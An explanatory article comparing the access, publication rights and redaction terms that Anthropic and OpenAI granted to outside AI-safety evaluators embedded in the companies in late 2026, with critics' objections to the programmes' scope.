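In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to allowing this. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. The idea had already been tried on a small scale. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

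Anthropic and OpenAI took longer to agree on terms than to make the promise. A Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, relays an earlier report that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. It announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the table, Anthropic's terms come from the NDTV story. OpenAI's come from Transluce, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, which quotes the company's announcement at length. A dash marks a term that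 these accounts don't give.

| Evaluator and developer | People and time | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see them | Its findings, without approval but subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | – | Material for a narrow review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
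| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected alignment tests, earlier transcripts, safety documents and a handful of models | Its own report, subject to redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
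| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | The internal workings of models during training | What it learns, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Accenture is missing because its work was at an early stage. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can make redactions, which they may dispute in public. Only METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and the widest access. The upper tiers weaken the argument that a developer must approve whole reports to protect its secrets, since Anthropic has given up that power over METR while keeping the right to remove specific facts.

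METR can tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, without revealing the contents. They had done this in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied both the full and redacted drafts.

NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as still off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic can have the same three categories removed from a report, which would mean that METR could see them but not publish them. The difference matters most for architecture, because if METR can't see it, it will have to take Anthropic's word about changes to it, as it took OpenAI's for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

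UA.News also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The company compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't ask them to leave, a difference that experts quoted by Reuters raised as a concern about both AI companies.

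OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are much tighter. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, they must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

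Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team reran a safety test until the model passed. If Apollo finds the failed runs in the logs, it can report them. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not what. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip reported as fact. But asking for an attestation also reveals to the company what an employee has said, and employees who know this may keep quiet.

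OpenAI has also accepted some restraints. It can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unflattering. The same rule applies to redactions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation connected with the company, which will receive Transluce's full findings. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because a model can do harm before its release.

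Critics said that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected to the assessments' narrow scope. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Thezvi added that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers who saw the programme as a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI had dismissed all three, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators.

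Some of the evaluators' accounts support the critics. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may do so, but judging by the published terms, Anthropic has come much closer to what both companies promised.

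Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is notable because it lets an outsider examine a developer's own evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI selects the evaluations and decides whether to grant requests for more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The two also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which OpenAI would show Transluce how its test results influence decisions to release a model.
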